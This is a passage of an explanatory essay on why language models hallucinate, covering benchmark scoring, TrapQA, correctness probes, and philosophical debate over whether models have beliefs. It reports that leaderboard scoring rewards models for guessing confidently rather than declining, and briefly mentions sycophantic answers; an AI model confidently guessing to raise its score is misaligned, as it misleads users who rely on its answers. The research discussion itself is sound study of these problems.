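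Net score also has a weakness, because a model that declines every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the newer version, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Whether new scoring would change the models

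Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that a different score would favour a particular method, but they didn't train any model under new scoring rules. Whether a new score would lead to better models depends on developers caring about it, and there is some reason to think they do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from ten tests, one of which was AA-Omniscience. But GPT-5.5 led that index despite its 86% hallucination rate, so including one test that penalises errors wasn't enough to stop a model that often guesses from coming first.

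The current index weights hallucination separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now contributes 10% of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. For a model that gets 60% right and 10% wrong, another guess raises the expected score only if it has about a 65% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any chance above zero would be enough. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the threshold depends on the model's other results, so nobody could state it in a prompt.

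GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions even though the main leaderboards gave no credit for declining. This complicates the claim that models keep guessing because of how leaderboards score them. OpenAI evidently had other reasons to reduce guessing, such as complaints from users or its own tests. Accuracy scores probably slow efforts to reduce guessing but don't prevent them.

Another worry is that models would learn to decline only when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state one, and that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out many answers a careful person would give, such as the season of a birthday instead of the date. Search can supply many missing facts, but the usual scoring still rewards a guess when search finds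 nothing.

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline, but the model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right to decide when to do so. The four models' negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that their estimates were too high or that the models didn't use them. Comparing two answers to the same question helps detect random guessing, as with Kalai's birthday, but not a mistake that the model repeats.

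## Wrong answers from models that hold the right fact

A model that never learned Kalai's birthday can only guess it. Other wrong answers come from models that state the relevant fact correctly when asked for it directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a test to distinguish these two kinds of error.

### Two scientists and one deciding fact

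The main part of TrapQA, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. One describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

The researchers ask in separate conversations whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. If a model answers both check questions correctly but still picks Einstein, it seems to have the fact but to have failed to use it.

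To find easily confused pairs, Hu and colleagues removed the names from profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and kept the 0.01% of pairs with the most similar profiles. They used Gemini to write the descriptions and deciding facts, and ChatGPT to filter out faulty questions. They then tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, without search or other tools.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Wrong | Both checks right | Wrong when both checks right | Share of errors with both checks right |
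|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Low | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | High | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
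| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. In six of the eight configurations, the model had answered both checks correctly in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Gemini's low error rates should be read with some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

The checks are yes-or-no questions, so a model can also pass them by luck. Suppose that whenever a model got exactly one check right, it knew that fact and guessed the other. Half of such guesses should be right, so about as many other questions would have both checks right because of a lucky guess, presumably with a similar error rate. On that assumption, luck explains only about 18 of Gemini's 74 errors with both checks right at high effort, but it could explain all 66 of Claude's. The evidence that models fail to use facts they know is therefore much stronger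 for some configurations than for others.

When the prompt included the profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models can therefore compare two profiles they are given, but they have more trouble when they must recall the deciding fact from their weights during the comparison. Whether such a model tracks the truth about Einstein's prize depends on what counts as its method, as it did with the two wordings that produced Berlin and Hamburg. The model may track the truth when asked about the prize directly but not when asked to choose between two physicists.

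The fact that rules out the wrong scientist seems to matter most. In all eight configurations, models made more errors when they missed only that fact than when they missed only the fact about the right scientist. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rates were 46% and 32%, respectively.

### Driving to the car wash

When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

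Hu and colleagues use this question as an illustration. They tested four models on 500 others in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. In one, you need to document a toll error for payroll, which scans receipts, but the toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. The correct answer is to give payroll a copy, but at least one model chose the original. DeepSeek got 36.4% of the 500 questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. On 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models was wrong.

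These questions don't separately check whether the model knows the relevant fact, which makes the errors harder to interpret. In another scenario, a tester is waiting to pull the "breakaway switch", and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. A model that didn't know the switch is part of the trailer would also get this wrong.

### Does the more common association win?

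Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by how often associations occur in training text. In their account, a prompt contains cues, which they call keys, and each key brings up a task. "50 metres" brings up choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" brings up getting the car to the place where the washing happens. The first pairing is probably far more common in text, so it tends to win. They write this as

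P(y_s | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k\*, t\*)] · [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)]

Here z is the prompt, y is an answer, and π(k, t) is how common the pairing of key k and task t is in the training text. The subscript s marks the shortcut and the asterisk marks the correct route. The last factor compares how confidently each route leads to its answer. If the shortcut pairing is five times as common and both routes are equally confident, the wrong answer gets roughly five times the probability of the right one.

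The derivation depends on a strong assumption. By Bayes' rule, the balance between the two keys after the model has processed the prompt is

P(k_s | z) / P(k\* | z) = [P(z | k_s) / P(z | k\*)] · [π(k_s) / π(k\*)]

The theorem sets the first factor on the right to 1, which assumes that once the prompt has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative probabilities. But the rest of the prompt includes the fact that decides between them. Taken literally, the assumption implies that a model would choose the same physicist if "never received the Nobel Prize" became "received the Nobel Prize".

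The experiment's results count against this strict version, since the content of the context evidently affects how often a model answers wrongly. A model's training frequencies stay the same from one prompt to the next, yet adding the two profiles cut DeepSeek's error rate from 37.23% to 3.38%. More reasoning, which also adds text for the model to work from, cut Claude's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%.

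Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when the two keys have often appeared together in training, because the model may then have learned which one matters. They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any route by at most a factor of B. The shortcut then still dominates if it is more than B² times as common, or more than nine times when B = 3. This version is easier to believe, but using it to predict particular errors requires measuring both B and the frequencies, and the researchers had no access to the models' training text.

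They could test one simple version of the frequency account, in which models prefer the more famous name, by scoring fame from the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but every configuration made fewer errors on those. GPT-5.2 at high effort got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The researchers infer that a link between a scientist and a particular award, post or institution misleads the models. That may be right, but they didn't measure those links either. A direct test would use a model with public training text, count how often each scientist appears with the deciding attribute, and check whether the counts predict the errors.

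### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic problems are a cleaner case because the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. For example, the argument "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises even though it is false. The argument "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid despite its true conclusion.

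Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave ten models 1,280 arguments of this kind. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, a narrower meaning than fitting the training text. The table shows the share that Qwen2.5-32B judged correctly without writing out its reasoning.

| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
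|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 67.5% |
| False | 60.9% | 98.0% |

The researchers measure the bias by averaging two differences in accuracy. Valid arguments were judged correctly 39.1 percentage points more often when their conclusion was true, and invalid ones 30.5 points more often when it was false, which gives a "content effect" of 0.348. A model that ignored the conclusion's truth would score 0, and one that judged only by it would score 1. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to 0.096.

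Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. They used differences between average activations to find one direction separating "valid" from "invalid" answers and another separating "true" from "false" on single statements. The two directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in their two main models. Directions for two unrelated judgements, such as whether an instruction was harmful, had cosine similarities with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

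Cosine similarity alone can mislead, as it did with truth directions, so the interventions are more informative. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the true/false direction flipped many of the models' judgements about validity, and doing the same with the validity direction flipped judgements about truth. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts where the two directions were more similar. The researchers then computed the difference between the average activations on the two tasks and added 1.5 times that difference to Qwen2.5-32B's activations while it judged validity. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 82%.

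Here the model's output does follow an internal mark for truth, and this makes its answers worse because the question is about logical form. But the overlap can't fully explain the bias, because writing out the reasoning greatly reduced it without significantly changing the similarity of the two directions. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the overlap arises because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model is rarely trained on text where validity and truth differ.

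### Looking for a warning sign inside the model

If a model can hold a fact and still answer wrongly, its activations might contain a sign of the error. The truth directions discussed earlier concern statements that researchers gave a model. The question here is whether a probe can detect errors in the model's own answers.

In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), a model answered each question several times. The researchers labelled a question "known" if every answer was right and "unknown" if every answer was wrong. Linear probes on the middle and later layers separated the two groups accurately. But these labels leave out questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, which are the most likely to involve a fact that it holds but doesn't always use.

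*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a stronger claim by Orgad and colleagues (2025), who reported that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens and that a model may encode the correct answer internally while outputting a wrong one. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had studied a related signal for whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question.

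A probe meant to detect whether an answer is correct can instead detect whether a name is familiar. Researchers have found three such confounds.

#### Obama and Chicago

Asked where Brenda Johnston was born, a model with no information about her may say Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may say Chicago, a city that training text mentions with him constantly. Both answers are wrong, but only the second comes from something the model learned about the person. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes detect this difference in recall rather than whether an answer is true. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, shows how easily the association misleads, since he taught there but studied elsewhere.)

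To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated", like Chicago, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated", like Portland, if it wasn't. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

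A probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its answer was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of answers about the least popular, so a detector that relied on familiarity would miss them.

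Training the model to decline questions had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that led to them.

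Some of the similarity comes from the sorting rule, which counts an error as associated only if it depends on the name more than a typical correct answer does. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the activations probably carry a little information about correctness beyond the strength of recall, though it is far too little to rely on.

#### Errors that other models share

Suppose Llama and Gemma both get a question about an obscure film wrong. A probe on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's error just by detecting that the question is hard. If a probe on Llama's own activations predicts Llama's errors no better, there is little reason to think it measures anything specific to Llama's recall.

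Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. The probes used only activations from the question, before the model answered. For two of the three models, another model's activations predicted errors on the full factual sets about as well as the model's own did. On the math sets, this was true of all three.

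But the models were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of questions, so any signal that predicted Gemma's success also predicted Llama's. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, but they closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In mathematics, they still gave no advantage.

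This selection also hurts the outside probe, because anything it learned about Gemma's own successes now makes its predictions worse. The size of the advantage is therefore hard to interpret, but its existence still suggests that factual recall leaves some trace specific to the model.

Much of what the probes detect comes from the wording of the question. When the researchers reduced each factual question to a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. Words like "obscure film" and "assistant director" suggest that a model will probably fail, even before it attempts an answer.

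#### A mistake the model would defend

A model can judge its own answer to be correct when it is wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates 14 × 14 as 197 instead of 196. Asked whether it believes the answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 86%. Because correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones might be detecting the judgement.

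Lu tested this on answers where correctness and the model's self-judgement conflict, meaning wrong answers that the model labels correct and right answers that it labels wrong. A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher, while a probe for self-judgement should do the opposite. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

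The first direction was the average difference between right and wrong answers, calculated without self-judgement labels. In each of four models, Lu fitted it on mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, using right and wrong answers that the model endorsed or rejected, in all four combinations. The self-judgement direction worked on the other subject every time, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44 at picking out right answers, which is worse than chance. The model rejects every right answer in this test, so a direction that still partly reflects self-judgement can rank those answers near the bottom.

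The test included only questions that produced both right and wrong answers in eight attempts, and only answers that the model judged with at least 70% confidence. This is an unusual selection, so we can't tell from Lu's results how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. A probe that follows the model's self-judgement could still catch many errors, but it would miss wrong answers that the model judges correct. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. A more flexible probe might also find a signal for correctness that these averages miss.

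### Catching the scientist errors

TrapQA tests error detection on cases where the model may hold the right facts. Hu and colleagues ran several detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Three detectors based on the model's activations had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66, and three based on its uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58. On questions where Llama had both facts, the best activation-based detector reached 0.73.

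Asking the larger models for their confidence gave mixed results. Claude at high effort reported an average of 88 out of 100 when its answers were right and 74 when they were wrong. DeepSeek at low effort averaged 85 in both cases.

A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987. This score isn't directly comparable with the other detectors' scores because only the checker had the profiles, which were also the source of the questions.

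Hu and colleagues also propose comparing a model's final answer with facts that it states separately, but they leave the evaluation to later work. Their published counts allow a rough estimate of the error rates for a system that chose the scientist only from the two check answers, and guessed at random when those answers didn't separate the candidates. At low effort, DeepSeek's error rate would fall from 37% to about 21%, and Claude's from 24% to about 12%. At high effort, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, slightly worse than when the models answered the original question. Asking for the facts one at a time seems to help most when a model does little reasoning. It also requires someone to know which two facts to ask about, and in Scientist QA the researchers had already chosen them.

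## Whether a model's internal states count as beliefs

Suppose a model says that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, then picks him when asked which physicist never won it. If a person did this, we might say that she believed the fact but failed to apply it, or that she had never really believed it. Philosophers disagree about whether either description could fit a language model.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They leave open whether any model has such a state.

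### Why the search moves inside the model

One way to measure a person's beliefs is to offer her money. You might ask for the probability x of rain tomorrow, and promise to pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her actual degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

p · (1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p) · (1 − x²)

The slope of her expected payment with respect to x is 2(p − x), so she does best by announcing x = p. If p is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents for an honest answer and 70 cents for claiming to be certain of rain.

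A language model can't collect the money, and it's unclear whether the model would care about it. Other measures have problems too. Millière and Buckner summarise an argument by Keeling and Street that a model's stated confidence is affected by the randomness of text generation, and that agreement between repeated answers depends on sampling settings the user controls.

Researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output.

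### Four standards

Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The test is to train a probe on some settled facts and score it on others. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the true sentences in a list of settled facts are also the ones that are easy to verify online, and a probe could be detecting that instead of truth.

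If developers trained a model on a library of consistent falsehoods, its tags would match the library and fail this standard, although a person raised on the same books would still have beliefs, though false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether the tags are reasonable given the training text. They decided against this for models trained on ordinary text because reasonableness is much harder to test, but they allow that it may suit models trained on artificial data.

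Coherence requires the tags to fit together as beliefs should. If a sentence gets a probability of 0.9, its negation should get 0.1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, although nobody knows which it is. However, tags can be consistent without describing the actual world, for example if they mark what would be true had Australia's Parliament stayed in Melbourne.

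Uniformity requires that one way of reading truth from a model's internal states work on every subject. Researchers can test this by training a probe on sentences about cities and applying it unchanged to sentences about plants or numbers. If the probe then labels true sentences false and false sentences true, the state does badly on this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might track truth with a different kind of state for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no way to read them on a new subject.

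Use requires the model to rely on the tags as a person relies on beliefs. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the prompt says that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is harder to test in general than in Othello-GPT, where the rules determine which moves should follow an edit to the model's internal board, because a belief guides action only in combination with an aim. An honest adviser and a liar who both stopped believing that umbrellas keep people dry would change their advice in different ways.

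### A state that reverses on "not"

Consider an imaginary probe that gives these scores, where 1 means true:

| Sentence | Actually true? | Probe's score | Score flipped after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The state classifies both affirmative sentences correctly but gets both negations wrong, so its accuracy across all four is only 50%. It also fails on coherence, because the scores for a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.9 for France and 0.1 for Spain.

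A researcher could repair the scores by flipping them whenever "not" appears, as in the last column, but then the researcher is handling the negation. The repair also fails on "Paris lies outside France", which contains no "not". The method would need a new rule for each way of denying something, so it lacks uniformity.

The state might still be part of a belief if later layers process the "not", as may happen in Llama. Researchers could test this by giving the model "Paris is not in France", pushing the state towards false, and asking whether the sentence is true. The model should output "yes" if the state represents Paris being in France, and "no" if it tags the whole sentence.

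The early probes behaved somewhat like this one. Adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut their accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The directions researchers later found in Llama's middle layers do better on accuracy and coherence, because they handle both affirmative and negated sentences. Uniformity is still in doubt, since probes that work on five kinds of truth did little better than chance on sycophantic answers. The evidence for use is weakest, because steering along the most general direction made correct answers slightly less likely. By these standards, the best candidates so far are only partly like beliefs.

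### Indifference to truth

Other writers doubt that truth plays any part in what models do, and draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive us about the facts, but necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to.

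*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that "bullshit" describes language models better than "hallucination" does. The paper applies the word to everything the models produce, not just their errors, which is the strongest part of its case. A model names a country's capital correctly and invents a birthday by the same process of predicting text, so a word that covers only the errors suggests that something went wrong only when it invented the birthday.

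In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They firmly claim that models produce at least the soft kind, but their July 2024 *Correction* shows that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions.

One reply is that a system can track truth as a means to something else. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce.

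Millière and Buckner describe a more direct reply, an argument by Mollo and Millière that post-training on human preferences selects internal states for their contribution to outputs that meet norms such as factual accuracy. Truth then influences which states survive training. A defender of the bullshit thesis could answer that a salesman whose customers keep catching his mistakes may become accurate without starting to care about accuracy. That seems right, but "indifferent to truth" can mean either not caring about truth or saying things that don't depend on the facts, and the salesman is now indifferent only in the first sense.

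It is also doubtful that a system without aims can be indifferent to truth. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) agrees that hallucination resembles bullshit but notes that a bullshitter understands the norm of truthfulness and could follow it if he wished. On Mácha's view, a model has no concept of truth, so it cannot disregard truth.

The thesis that language models produce bullshit, meaning statements made without concern for truth, cannot rest on that lack of concern alone. A calculator has no concern for truth either, but people don't call its sums bullshit, because it is designed to display the right answer. The thesis must therefore also rest on how developers design and train a model. It fits a base model better than one trained against a proof checker, and it fits a model's answer about a stranger's birthday better than its answer about the capital of Australia.

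### Sentences without propositions

Mácha argues that models have no internal representation of propositions, which are complete claims that can be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France." In Mácha's view, models represent meaning at the level of tokens, such as "Paris," which are neither true nor false, so truth can't constrain what the models generate.

He separates this from the lack of a reliable source of truth. A model trained only on true sentences might still fail to represent them properly, and one that could represent propositions would be of little use if nobody supplied it with true ones. He mainly wants to address confabulation, in which a model confidently asserts something that appears nowhere in its training text. To remedy it, he proposes representing simple propositions directly in the model's basic layer of vectors.

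Probe results count against the strong version of this thesis. Swapping the city names in "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" makes both sentences false, although the pair still contains the same words. A probe that separates the true pair from the false pair must therefore be using information about how the words combine. Mácha could reply that a difference a probe can read isn't yet a proposition, because a proposition must also behave correctly under "not", "and" and "if". This requirement is close to the coherence standard, which current models meet only in part.

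Even if the thesis is a fair description of current models, it doesn't explain all hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' theorem concerns only the probabilities that a system gives to statements, so it would apply equally to a system that kept a list of every proposition it had read. If that system had no entry for Kalai's birthday but stayed calibrated to text full of birthdays, it would still guess. The errors about scientists in TrapQA fit Mácha's account better, because a model can often state the deciding fact without that fact constraining its answer.

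### Representations without settled aims

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and cite evidence that models meet each one.

| Condition | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes on Llama-2 can read where places are and when events happened |
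| The states help cause the output | Editing Othello-GPT's board changes its moves |
| The states support something like reasoning | A model trained on modular (clock-style) addition went from memorised answers to a general method |
| Relations among the states mirror relations in the world | After examples of colour codes for reds, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues |
| A selection process shaped the states | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error |

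They acknowledge results that point the other way, such as the impossible map of Manhattan. Some of the best evidence also comes from small models trained on one task, so it is clearer evidence of what such networks can learn than of what a chat assistant has learned.

On most theories, belief requires more than this, because beliefs guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes it's raining will take an umbrella.

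The behaviour of coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as editors and file systems, is some evidence for such dispositions. These agents divide a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to describe this as acting on beliefs about the code. But the user sets the goal, and an agent without lasting memory retains nothing between sessions. A small change in the prompt can also greatly alter a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

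They suggest two ways a model could have beliefs even though its outputs are inconsistent. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, but those beliefs would be very short-lived, and this wouldn't explain contradictions within one conversation. Alternatively, a model might have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its outputs might vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. To test this, researchers would need to identify the beliefs independently of the outputs, which the probes can't yet do reliably.

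Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, which suggests another objection, because a model's weights are fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adapt to information in the prompt, so the activations during a conversation might count as beliefs even if nothing in the weights does. They conclude that models have representations, but leave open whether models have the dispositions that belief requires.

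Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner also summarise, defend the bolder view that we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. They argue that we speak literally and reliably when we say a model answered our question, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer. A critic can deny that we mean "answered" in the full sense, since we also say that a cash machine refused a card without concluding that it intended to.

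### Asking a model what the user believes

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a widely reported study, examined whether models can keep track of what a *user* believes, not whether models have beliefs of their own. It tested 24 models on 13,000 questions covering 13 tasks. James Zou and Mirac Suzgun led the work, according to Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025).

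In the task that drew the most attention, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. X is true in half of the 1,000 questions and false in the rest. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said that they believe X.

GPT-4o got 98.2% right when X was true and 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. These models date from May 2024 and January 2025, so the figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), a preprint covering an older set of 15 models, reported 92.1% accuracy for true beliefs and 54.4% for false ones.

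A model fails this task if it doesn't confirm that the user holds the belief. If a patient says she believes that antibiotics cure colds, a note stating that she doesn't believe this would be wrong, even though antibiotics don't cure colds. Some coverage got this backwards, such as Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, which reported that the models "failed to correct the false belief".

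*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) investigated the cause by testing ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with different verbs. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I believe" and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". The reversal makes sense if the models were judging the claim itself, since a model that judges a claim true may then deny that the user doubts it.

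The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Another model classified a sample of the reasoning texts, and about 43% of them mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those texts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions for four expressions, including "I believe" and "I think". Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

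They also reduced how much the models attended to the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, and the model remained nearly as good at judging whether those claims were true. The other models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

So these models can often report the user's belief, but they tend to answer a different question. That is a fault in an assistant that takes notes or interviews patients, and the instruction doesn't remove it completely. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed models, such as current versions of GPT or Claude.

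The gap arises because the models' answers depend on whether the claim is true, or at least on something that goes with truth, such as familiarity, so the failure doesn't show that models can't tell true claims from false ones. In the Stanford-led study, the most recent models were also over 90% reliable at judging whether claims were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*. The task also doesn't show whether a model has beliefs of its own, since a one-line program that always printed "yes" would score 100%.

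### Representing, believing and knowing

People who say that a model "knows" that Canberra is the capital of Australia may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

They may mean that the model *represents* the fact. This requires an internal state that meets Millière and Buckner's information and use conditions and is also capable of error, which is harder to establish than it sounds. In their example, flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state meant "fly or bee", it would never be wrong. To count the response to a bee as a mistake, we have to say what the state is for, usually by pointing to the process that selected it, which for a language model is training. Othello-GPT's board is a strong case of representation, but few people would feel a need to add that the network believes a disc is on E6.

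To say that a model *believes* a fact is to claim that its representation of the fact also functions as a belief. The representation should guide the model across different wordings and tasks, combine sensibly with its other representations and aims, and change when good evidence contradicts it. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked directly, but plans a trip to Sydney to visit the federal Parliament, it is doubtful whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital.

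Saying that a model *knows* a fact, rather than just believes it, adds that the belief is true and that its truth isn't luck. Nozick's two conditions try to rule out luck. A model could believe a popular misconception, but that wouldn't be knowledge, because the belief would be false. It could also believe the right date for a stranger's birthday because of an error in its training text, and then the belief would be true only by luck. On the usual view that knowledge requires belief, a model without beliefs knows nothing, however accurate its answers are.

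A model's accuracy can be useful even if the model has no beliefs. A chemist with good reason to trust an instrument can learn from its reading that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, even though the instrument has no beliefs.

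## News answers written from retrieved pages

A language model with fixed weights contains no information about events after its training. Developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot searches the web or a private collection of documents and writes its answer from the results. The retrieved pages may be unverified, and the model still generates every sentence of the answer.

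### One question in five steps

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One question was how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, according to a Turkish news report on the results, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini gave an incorrect figure of 12,210.

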